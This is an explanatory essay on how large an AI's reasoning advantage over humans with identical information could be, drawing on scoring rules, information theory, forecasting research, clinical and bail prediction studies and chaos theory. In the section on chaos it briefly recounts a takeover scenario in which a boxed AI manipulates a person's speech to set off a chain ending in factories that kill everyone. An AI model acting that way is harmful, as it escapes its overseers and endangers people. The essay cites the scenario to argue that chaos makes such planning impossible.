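# How large an AI's advantage is over humans who have the same information

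## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may do better than a person because it has information the person lacks, or because it reasons better about information they both have. Researchers disagree about how large an advantage better reasoning alone can give. The answer matters for forecasting, for strategy, and for the claim that advanced AI would outcompete human institutions, meaning the firms, governments, markets and other organisations that pool many people's judgement, resources and tools.

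In chess, the program and the grandmaster look at the same board, and the program hardly ever loses. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman write in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that no meaningful competition remains between the best human players and software on an ordinary laptop. But before an election, two forecasters can read the same polls and news, and the better one will still often be wrong. If a good forecaster gives each of ten candidates a 70% chance, about three will lose.

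Most contests between AI and people lie between these cases. A firm that sets prices or a diplomat who negotiates a treaty works from partial evidence, as the election forecaster does, but also makes many moves against opponents, as the chess player does. Would an AI's advantage in such work look like the chess program's or like the better forecaster's? The writer Scott Alexander asks a narrower version of this question in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He writes that AI forecasters have come close to the best people, and that within a year or two they will either level off at or slightly above the human level or go far beyond it.

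### What "the same information" means

Two agents have the same information about a case when they have the same observations of it, such as the same board position, polls or patient file. They may still differ in background knowledge, tools and ability to gather more observations. Any of these differences can produce an advantage that an onlooker mistakes for better reasoning.

**Background knowledge** is what an agent learned before the case came up. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads and hears about 2 million tokens (words or fragments of words) a year, and they expect developers to train future AI systems on about a trillion. A person would need about 500,000 years to take in that much (their essay gives 5 million, which does not match their own figures). A doctor and an AI system can therefore read the same file but draw on very different amounts of knowledge about past cases.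 Someone who sees only their diagnoses cannot tell whether the better one came from better reasoning or wider reading.

The comparison depends on whether the humans may use **tools**. A grandmaster may not consult a computer during a tournament game, but a company may consult whatever it likes. Barak and Edelman therefore compare an AI system that makes its own long-term plans with people who use AI systems built for short-term tasks, and reject the comparison with unaided humans. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run and staffed entirely by AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly compare AI with trained people, particularly in teams and with simple automated tools. They concede that tools do not always make up for the human's disadvantage, since a chess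 player paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it.

**The power to gather more evidence** matters whenever the evidence is not fixed in advance. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked an AI forecasting system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes, and for $8, the system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. A person could have read the same sources but would have needed much longer. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters (people selected for their record of accurate probability forecasts) would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer such a question. The one superforecaster he asked put the chance at 5 to 10%, so the extra reading had not led the system to a noticeably different answer.

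Reasoning also helps an agent decide what to look for, but it cannot replace observation. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which agents test hypotheses one after another. More intelligent agents reach the productive hypotheses earlier. But every agent needs a fixed number of confirmations, and each test takes a set time, so even an agent with unlimited foresight cannot finish before it has run that many tests. This limit is built into the simulation, and it applies to real problems only to the extent that they also require a minimum number of tests.

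### Edge, ceiling and headroom

An agent's edge is the average amount by which it does better than another agent per decision, per forecast or per round. An agent wins reliably if it wins nearly every contest. It can have an edge without winning reliably. For example, a gambler who bets on heads with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time has an edge on every toss but still loses almost half of them. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) makes a similar point about agents that interact in the physical world, where a slight advantage in prediction and response time does not immediately give an agent the upper hand.

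The ceiling is the best performance that any reasoner could reach from the given evidence. Marcus Hutter formalizes the idea in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). His measure gives every agent a score between zero and one, equal to its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. Chess also has a ceiling because optimal strategies exist, although real players only get closer to them. The existence of a ceiling doesn't tell us how close people already are to it, and Hutter leaves that question open.

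Headroom is the distance between present human performance and the ceiling. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that headroom can be small for two reasons. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well, which means the ceiling is low. In either case, a superintelligence can gain little advantage over people.

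Irreducible uncertainty, which remains even after a reasoner has used the evidence perfectly, keeps a ceiling low. How much remains depends on what counts as the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that further measurement can remove from uncertainty about how the future will unfold. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, further observation is relatively unlikely to settle anything. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the difference is one of degree. It argues that a being with complete foreknowledge would also put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, and that facts nobody yet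 knows could prove decisive.

This dispute matters less than it seems to when we compare two agents with the same observations. Better reasoning could not have supplied the measurements of YR4 that astronomers had yet to make, so the uncertainty was irreducible for anyone who had only the earlier data, even though the asteroid's path was not a matter of chance.

### Calibration and the Brier score

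Good forecasters are often wrong about single events, so evaluators need a way to grade probabilities. One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen.

Calibration does not show how much a forecaster knows. Suppose half of the events in a set have a 70% chance given the evidence, and the other half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who cannot tell the two groups apart and says 60% every time will be well calibrated, since about 60% of the events will happen. A forecaster who can tell them apart will say 70% for one group and 50% for the other, which is equally well calibrated and more useful.

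The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Let p be the probability that the evidence supports and q the probability that the forecaster states. The expected score is then

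p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the evidence, so no forecaster can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for imperfect reasoning, and it is zero when the forecaster states exactly the probability that the evidence supports. A forecaster therefore cannot improve the expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Because the second term is a square, small errors of judgement add very little to the penalty. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01, and an error of thirty points adds 0.09.

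### A 70% forecast against a 60% forecast

Suppose an AI and a human have the same evidence, which supports a 70% chance of some event. The AI uses the evidence perfectly and says 70%, while the human is slightly too cautious and says 60%.

| | Chance | AI's score | Human's score | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.16 | AI, by 0.07 |
| It does not happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.36 | Human, by 0.13 |
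| Expected score | | 0.21 | 0.22 | AI, by 0.01 |

The AI has reached the ceiling of 0.21. The human's headroom and the AI's edge are both 0.01. A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% would expect a score of 0.25, so the human has made three quarters of the improvement that the evidence allows.

On a single event, the AI's forecast scores better than the human's 70% of the time. Greater intelligence could not raise that figure, because any forecast above 60% beats the human's only if the event happens, and any forecast below 60% beats it only if the event does not. An AI that forecast 61% would win just as often as one that forecast 70%, even though its expected score would be only about 0.002 better than the human's. An overconfident AI that forecast 90% would also win 70% of the time, although its expected score of 0.25 is worse than the human's. How often a forecaster wins is therefore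 a different measure from how well it forecasts on average, and a single event is poor evidence of either.

The example is also simplified, because in practice nobody is told that the evidence supports 70%, and judges can only estimate a forecaster's edge from many resolved questions. People could also disagree about whether this kind of edge should count. A human who says 60% whenever the evidence supports 70% is poorly calibrated, and Narayanan and Kapoor list poor calibration among the "well-known but minor human limitations". They say it is unclear how much their prediction about forecasting should allow for it.

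### Two positions

Some writers argue that superior reasoning gives rapidly diminishing returns in an unpredictable world. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. Barak and Edelman apply the idea to long-range strategy and expect AI to be far more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive. Heninger and Johnson derive limits on prediction from chaotic systems, in which small errors in the known starting state grow exponentially. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Daniel Reeves takes a similar view. He co-authored a 2010 study in which, Alexander reports, prediction markets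 beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6% on sports results and box-office revenue.

The other position is that better reasoning wins contests even where nobody can predict single events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot say what move Garry Kasparov will make, and his guess would be the same for a lesser grandmaster in the same position, yet he believes that Kasparov is the stronger player. That belief mainly predicts who will win. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones and can compound very quickly. The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level.

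Some writers don't fully fit either side. The AI Futures Project itself grants that the room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much". Alexander sees about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people, but he has a modest gain in mind, perhaps 4 to 12 percentage points on a prediction market at 50%. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that noise and complexity may limit even a superhuman predictor's advantage, but thinks this does not obviously conflict with expecting AI to become very capable.

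## How a better reasoner gets more from the same evidence

### The cap on the edge

A forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the event's true probability and q is the forecast. The first term is irreducible uncertainty, so an AI's edge over a human can be no larger than the human's second term, which measures forecasting error.

Suppose a human states h and an AI states a, both from the same evidence. Both scores contain p(1 − p), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The AI's edge is

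(h − p)² − (a − p)².

The AI's error can't be less than zero, so it can't beat a human by more than (h − p)², the human's own distance from the ceiling. The same limit holds for averages over many questions. Even a perfect AI gains 0.10 per question only if the human is typically off by about 32 percentage points.

The cap is exact but hard to measure, because nobody knows p. A track record does not reveal p, since a well-calibrated forecaster may still give the same probability to events that are not equally likely. Only someone who can tell those events apart will expose the error. A better forecaster's results therefore give a minimum for how much humans could improve, and a still better forecaster may raise that minimum.

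A small difference in score can also matter a lot to someone who has to choose. Suppose the evidence supports 60% and the human says 49%. The penalty is only about 0.012. But if the question requires a yes or no, the human answers no and is right 40% of the time, while a perfect reasoner answers yes and is right 60% of the time. This happens only when the error moves the human's estimate across the point where the choice changes, here 50%.

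### The same cap with a logarithmic score

Another common measure is the logarithmic score. It charges the forecaster −log₂ of the probability given to whatever happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100% pays nothing, one who gave it 50% pays 1 bit, and one who gave it 0% pays an infinite amount. The expected score is

H(p) + D(p‖q).

The entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), depends only on the evidence, as p(1 − p) does in the Brier score. The relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, is D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It measures how far the stated probabilities are from those the evidence supports, and it is zero only when they match. An AI's advantage can't exceed D(p‖h), the human's relative entropy.

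The Brier score and the logarithmic score can give different weight to the same error. If the evidence supports 70% and the human says 60%, the penalty is 0.01 on the Brier score and 0.031 bits on the logarithmic score. If the evidence supports 1% and the human says 0.1%, the Brier penalty falls to 0.00008, but the logarithmic penalty is still 0.020 bits. So a better reasoner can improve a good deal on a person who misjudges rare events under the logarithmic score, but hardly at all under the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the relevant one for a gambler who keeps reinvesting winnings. It also sets no limit on the advantage over someone who gives a possible event zero probability.

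No calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data contain about something else, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. For example, if a hospital computes a risk score from a patient's file, the score cannot contain more information about the patient's illness than the file and the scoring formula together. The formula may reflect what researchers learned from thousands of other patients, but that is background knowledge from other observations.

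### When limited computation hides the structure

Despite the inequality, a better reasoner can get more from the same evidence, because the standard definition of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Under the standard definition, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to a reader who can't.

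Suppose two analysts have the same encrypted message, which reveals whether an attack will come at dawn or at dusk. Both times were equally likely beforehand. The analyst who can decrypt the message gives the right answer 100% and gets a Brier score of 0. The analyst who can't decrypt it gives each answer 50% and gets 0.25. The cap still applies. Because the message determines the answer, p is either 0 or 1 and the irreducible part of the score is zero, so the second analyst's entire 0.25 is headroom.

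In chess, too, the position and the rules determine the best move, so a reasoner with enough computation could find it with certainty, and humans fall short only through errors of reasoning. An election forecaster's evidence does not settle the result, at least not for any reasoner we can imagine building.

Xu and colleagues turn the idea into a measure that they call V-information. V stands for the set of prediction models that an agent is able to use. The agent's remaining uncertainty about an outcome Y, after it sees data X, is the lowest expected logarithmic score that any model in V can reach:

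H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over models f in V, of the expected value of −log f(Y given X).

V-information is how much X reduces that uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). In the dawn-or-dusk case, it is 1 bit if V contains the decryption program and zero if it doesn't. If V contains every possible model, V-information equals ordinary information. Unlike ordinary information, V-information can increase through computation. For example, once someone decrypts the message, both analysts can use it.

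Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a set of models never worsens its best score. This supports the idea that a more capable reasoner should do at least as well as a weaker one on the same evidence, but only on average and only if it finds the right model. They also warn that an agent with a very flexible set of models and few examples may overfit, mistaking accidents in the data for patterns. Even a reasoner that gains on average can lose in single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information in a particular input can be negative, in which case the model would have done better to ignore it.

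#### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that V-information limits the time an agent needs to run a model but ignores the time it needs to find one. They apply one limit, T, to both. Among all programs that run within T, they select the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to describe the data given the program. The length of the selected program is the data's **epiplexity**, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The expected number of remaining bits is the **time-bounded entropy**, which measures what looks random to that observer, even if it isn't.

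One of their experiments shows how differently problems respond to extra computation. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The team trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. The starting row determines the answer, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle in every case.

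| Rule | Behaviour | What happened as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Regular and repeating | The models quickly reached the best possible predictions |
| Rule 30 | Apparently random | The models made no progress |
| Rule 54 | Complex but partly regular | The models kept improving as they used more computation |

A stronger reasoner gains little on Rule 15, because weak reasoners already solve it, and little on Rule 30 unless it is enormously stronger. Rule 54 is the only one of the three where each addition of computing power gives a further advantage. Heninger and Johnson say headroom may be small because a task is too easy or too hard. Both reasons apply here, even though the answers to these problems are never in doubt in principle.

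In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the models. The models' loss fell to h bits, the lowest possible without the hidden cells, but the computation needed to reach that limit grew exponentially with h.

For most natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to turn some of the apparent randomness into structure, although they show an exception. The size of the dataset eventually limits how much structure anyone can extract. They estimate that, at the compute budget they used, more than 99% of the information in a large set of small images was random. We can't infer from that figure how much a better reasoner would gain on a practical question, because most of the randomness is in exact pixel values that nobody needs to predict. They also caution that epiplexity, their measure of structure, includes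 structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

An advantage that comes from discovery may also be temporary. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the theory to markets, where an investor with limited computation has to discover patterns that may be partly deterministic. If someone gives the investor the program that generates the prices, little may be left to discover. It seems to follow that an AI that finds a pattern first has an advantage only until people learn of it, from a publication or by watching what the AI does, since they would not have to repeat the search that found it.

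### Bias, information and noise

These theories describe what a reasoner could gain. To see what human forecasters actually lose, we need to take their errors apart. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, use three components:

- **bias** is systematic error, such as a habit of overestimating the chance of change;
- **information** is the value of the relevant signals that the forecaster actually uses;
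- **noise** is variation in the forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome.

They explain the model with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The forecasts below are based on their example, and the scores are calculated with the Brier formula.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.19 |
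| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |
| Knows the first toss but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

The last three forecasters have the same useful information. A moderate bias makes the third only slightly less accurate. The fourth is unbiased, since the average forecast is still 25%, but noise makes this forecaster less accurate than someone who knows nothing.

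For real questions, the model adds up many signals, past and future, and the event happens if the total is positive. Bias is the difference between the average total and the average of a forecaster's reading of the signals. Information is the extent to which the total and the reading vary together, and noise is the rest of the variation in the reading. Researchers can't separate bias from noise in a forecast of a single event, so they need many forecasts of many events.

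Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to geopolitical forecasts that thousands of volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organisers tried to improve accuracy by training people in probability, putting them in teams, and grouping the top 2% of each year together as superforecasters. According to the blog Commoncog, they originally meant all three methods to reduce cognitive biases. But noise reduction contributed most to the improvement from each method. Training hardly changed bias, which was 0.46 on the model's scale among untrained individuals and 0.45 among trained ones.

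The superforecasters' advantage also came mainly from lower noise. Lower bias contributed too. Ordinary trained teams had a mild tendency to expect too much change (a bias of 0.22), which was almost absent among superforecasters (−0.09). Satopää and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the model. Removing bias or noise made the fit worse, but assuming that the groups had equal information made little difference. This suggests that the groups differed more in how well they handled information than in how much they had. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the volunteers could look things up and the model's information component doesn't distinguish reading more from understanding more.

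#### What a perfect reader of the same signals would gain

We can also use the model to estimate the value of better reasoning alone. To test their method, Satopää and colleagues simulated a group meant to resemble untrained forecasters, on questions where change happens 21% of the time. They set the group's bias at 0.5, its information at 0.2 and its noise at 1.0. With these values, their formula gives the following approximate scores.

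| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Untrained forecaster | 0.27 |
| The same, without bias | 0.22 |
| The same, without noise | 0.18 |
| The same, without bias or noise | 0.15 |
| Someone who always says 21% | 0.17 |

A perfect reasoner with the same information would beat the untrained forecaster by about 0.13, a large margin, but would beat someone who always says 21% by only about 0.02. Most of the untrained forecaster's disadvantage in this example comes from reacting to things they should have ignored, and the very simple rule of always saying 21% removes most of it. The values are illustrative, and superforecasters start much closer to the perfect reasoner's score.

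Groups can remove noise as well. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging many people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. According to the summary in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, teamwork reduced noise a great deal however far ahead people were forecasting. It also improved their information in the short term and reduced their bias in the long term. A comparison between an AI and one person therefore overstates the AI's edge over an organisation that pools several people's judgement.

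### Comparisons on the same case files

#### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists compared people and formulas on the same files long before machine learning. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes two ways to combine facts about a person, such as test results, interview ratings and life history. In the clinical method, a professional thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the prediction. Across 136 studies on a wide range of subjects, the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the clinical one. Meehl later estimated that no more than 5% of those studies favoured the clinician, as reported in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

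The formulas in these studies were far simpler than a modern AI system. Their great advantage is that they always give the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician may not. This fits the finding that noise causes much of human error. Because the improvement came without intelligence, it is only weak evidence that more intelligence would bring much more accuracy.

The gains were also moderate. In the most rigorous comparisons from 67 studies of mental health practitioners, statistical methods were about 13% more accurate than the practitioners. But in medicine, the few direct comparisons of doctors with simple diagnostic rules rarely showed the rules to be better overall. The rules and the doctors often differed mainly in their threshold for diagnosing illness. That threshold depends on how one weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, so a different threshold need not reflect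 better or worse reasoning.

#### Judges and bail

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied how judges decide whether to release or jail defendants before trial, a decision that depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to make that prediction from case records, and concluded that judges release many high-risk people while jailing many low-risk ones. The model is several generations old and has no general reasoning ability, so the study doesn't measure current AI, but it does show how hard it is to make a fair comparison.

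The researchers could observe whether defendants returned to court only if judges had released them. Imagine 100 defendants whose files are identical. The judge also sees them in person, releases 60 who seem reliable, and jails the other 40. Of the 60 released, 6 fail to appear. Of the 40 jailed, 16 would have failed to appear if released, but no record shows this. A model trained on the released defendants learns that people with such files fail to appear 10% of the time, and it recommends releasing all 100, of whom 22 would fail to appear.

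In this example the judge has more information than the model. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest* mentions the defendant's demeanour among the factors that may influence judges beyond the basic facts of the case. Demeanour could be a useful signal, or it could be noise that the judge mistakes for one, in which case the model benefits from not having it.

Researchers can work around the missing outcomes if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. They start with defendants released by a lenient judge, whose outcomes are all known. The model picks which of these defendants to jail until it has jailed as many as a stricter judge would. Researchers then compare failures among those still free with failures among those the stricter judge released. This tests the model only on decisions for which outcomes exist, and it works only if the two judges see similar defendants.

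A better prediction also does not always lead to a better decision. According to the digest, the risk of failing to appear is the only legal basis for detention in non-felony cases in New York City, and the researchers built the model to predict that risk. They did not assess what bail amount a judge should set. When a decision has several aims, a model that predicts one of them well may serve the others badly.

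#### Doctors and a language model

A study published in *Science* on 30 April 2026 comes closer to testing general reasoning on the same evidence. Adam Rodman, a clinical researcher at Beth Israel in Boston, and his colleagues used the records of real emergency patients to compare a language model with two experienced physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that they made the comparison at three moments, from the patient's first assessment on arrival to admission to the hospital. At each point, the model saw only the electronic record and the limited information that had been available to the physicians. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* identifies the model as a preview version of OpenAI's o1 and adds that earlier successes of this kind involved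 curated case studies.

In the early cases, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with about 50 to 55% for the physicians. These figures come from a *Science* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Is Starting to Beat Doctors at Making Correct Diagnoses*. The Slop, a minor news site, says there were 76 cases. It also reports that with more data the model rose to 82% and the physicians to between 70 and 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

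If those details are right, the model's early lead amounts to between 9 and 13 patients out of 76. A success rate of 67% on so few cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It was widest when the record was shortest, and it shrank as test results arrived. We would expect this if the later evidence made the diagnosis obvious to everyone, although with 76 cases the shrinkage could be chance.

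In the terms of the bias, information and noise model, an AI can gain an advantage by using a signal that humans have left unused. In one case, a patient's treatment was not working, and the medical team suspected that the blood thinners had failed. The Slop reports that the AI picked out a history of lupus in the record, which the doctors could also have read. Lupus could explain the inflammation in the patient's lungs.

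Several things limit what we can conclude from the study:

- The model had read far more medical text than any doctor, so part of its edge may be background knowledge.
- Doctors normally see and question the patient. A test on written records gives both sides the same information by taking away some of what doctors rely on.
- A diagnosis counted as a success if it was very close, and a better diagnosis does not always lead to better treatment.

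Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use large language models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients. But OpenAI has released much stronger models since o1, so current systems may well get more from the same files.

All three comparisons suggest that trained people miss some of the useful information in the files they work with, and that machines can extract part of what they miss. None shows an advantage as large as a chess program's over a grandmaster.

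### How much could an extreme reasoner extract?

These studies can't show what a far more intelligent system would do with the same files. Yudkowsky argues that it would do vastly more. His story *That Alien Message* imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and an Einstein is one person in a thousand. One night the stars begin to change brightness in a pattern that turns out to be a message, and the whole civilisation works on it. According to the summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient in an absolute sense, and a large team that studied such a transmission bit by bit could deduce principles like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

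The story also contains a stronger claim. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It would consider the theory as a hypothesis, though perhaps a less likely one than Newton's mechanics. The blogger titotal quotes this passage and examines whether it could be true.

The main objection is that the frames don't contain the evidence. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 centimetres. Newton's law implies that gravity grows slightly stronger as the apple falls, but over 2 centimetres this changes its position by less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. The corrections from general relativity are smaller still. Three frames can't properly test even whether the acceleration is constant, because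 some constant acceleration will fit any three positions, and a test needs a fourth.

A naive viewer might even take the video as evidence against Newton's law that all masses attract one another, because two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other. To reconcile the law with the video, the viewer has to suppose that an unseen body, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple, lies outside the picture.

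Defenders of the claim reply that this treats the superintelligence like a physics student with one problem to solve. They argue that a better comparison is AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Hutter's measure. AIXI considers every computable explanation and favours the simple ones. The equations of general relativity might fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images contain megabytes of data. A real picture also shows far more than an apple, including light, shadows, textures and plants that bend under their own weight. An agent that considers what lies outside the frame could easily think of a planet.

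But to explain a picture, the agent has to work out the laws of physics and also that there is a camera on a planet with apples. A description of the camera and its surroundings may be much longer than the laws themselves. Nobody has calculated how much probability AIXI would assign to each possible explanation, so the dispute over whether it would consider relativity remains open.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Yudkowsky's claim is about which hypotheses a reasoner would think of, and the objection is about which hypotheses the evidence can support. A reasoner may think of general relativity because it is mathematically simple, but these three frames give it almost no reason to prefer the theory to Newton's. Its probability for relativity would depend almost entirely on what it believed before it saw the apple. To find out which theory is right, it would need other evidence,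 such as the orbit of Mercury.

The argument from AIXI also assumes unlimited computation. Finzi and colleagues accept that very short programs might describe natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but they expect these programs to need more computation than any physically possible observer could perform.

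## How far the evidence settles the outcome

The irreducible part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), is zero for a chess position or an encrypted message. It can be large for next month's weather or a child's future school grades, and it usually grows as the forecaster looks further ahead. Chaos theory explains why it grows and, for some systems, how fast.

### The horizon of a chaotic system

A forecaster never knows the present state of a system exactly. In a chaotic system, a small starting error δ₀ grows exponentially, so after a time t it is about

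δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt).

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of up to Δ, the forecast stays useful until δ(t) reaches Δ. Solving for the time gives the forecast's horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The error doubles every ln 2/λ, so halving the starting error adds one doubling time to T. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller adds about ten doubling times, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand.

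Suppose errors double every day, and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times as large as the present starting error.

| Starting error | Horizon |
|---|---|
| As at present | 10 days |
| Half as large | 11 days |
| A tenth as large | 13 days |
| A thousandth as large | 20 days |

Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. To forecast one more day ahead, a forecaster has to halve the error again, however many times they have already halved it.

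Two forecasters with the same measurements also share the errors in those measurements. Heninger and Johnson list other sources of uncertainty, including theories untested under the present conditions, rounding errors in the calculation, outside forces the forecaster left out, and the random motion of atoms. A better reasoner can improve the theory and the calculation. It can also estimate the starting state better by checking noisy measurements against one another and against what earlier ones implied. But it can't make the instruments more precise or supply readings that nobody took.

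If the better reasoner halves the error in the estimated starting state, it can predict further ahead than its rival by the time it takes an error to double. Most of its advantage is on questions that fall between the two reasoners' horizons, since both do well on questions inside the shorter horizon and neither does well beyond the longer one.

The atmosphere may impose an even stricter limit, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in physics-based simulations, tiny errors grow quickly in areas of rising warm air and condensation, spread to larger scales, and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added a day, the second half a day,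 the third a quarter, and so on, the total gain would never exceed two days.

### What chaos rules out and what it leaves open

Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns in any system that we can prove to be chaotic, because nobody can base plans on predictions that are impossible to make. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it affects things we can see, sometimes surprisingly quickly. For this reason, they argue, nobody could have the knowledge that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, when he described a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing would be uncertain.

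*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, gives an example of a plan that chaos rules out. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point it would pass through something chaotic.

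Heninger and Johnson concede that the argument leaves a good deal open. In simple chaotic systems, forecasters can still predict the statistics. For example, weather records show how often it rains in Paris at a given time of year, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day ten years from now. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than people do. In more complicated systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Some patterns still hold, such as the way a turbulent fluid distributes its energy among large and small eddies, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But it can't recover the detailed information that chaos has made useless for prediction.

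It's also unclear how far the argument applies to people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence at every scale from molecules to societies and finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at most of them. For example, the retina responds regularly to a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second, but chaotically to one that flashes more than fifteen times. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity in the whole brain show chaos or noise. Road traffic can be chaotic. Financial markets are harder to judge, partly because traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. Chaos may also limit how well anyone can predict what firms and governments will do, but nobody has proved that it does.

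Even where performance has a limit, that limit may be far above the human level. AI Impacts itself notes that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

### Steering without predicting

Prediction is only one use of intelligence. The essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that chaos limits how skilled a player can become, because nobody can plan around a ball whose path is unpredictable after a few bounces. A critic replied that the example does not show where that limit is, even for humans. The essay partly grants this, since it observes that players improve by avoiding the chaos and practising where the game is more predictable. For example, a player who keeps the ball near the flippers does not need to predict its path many bounces ahead.

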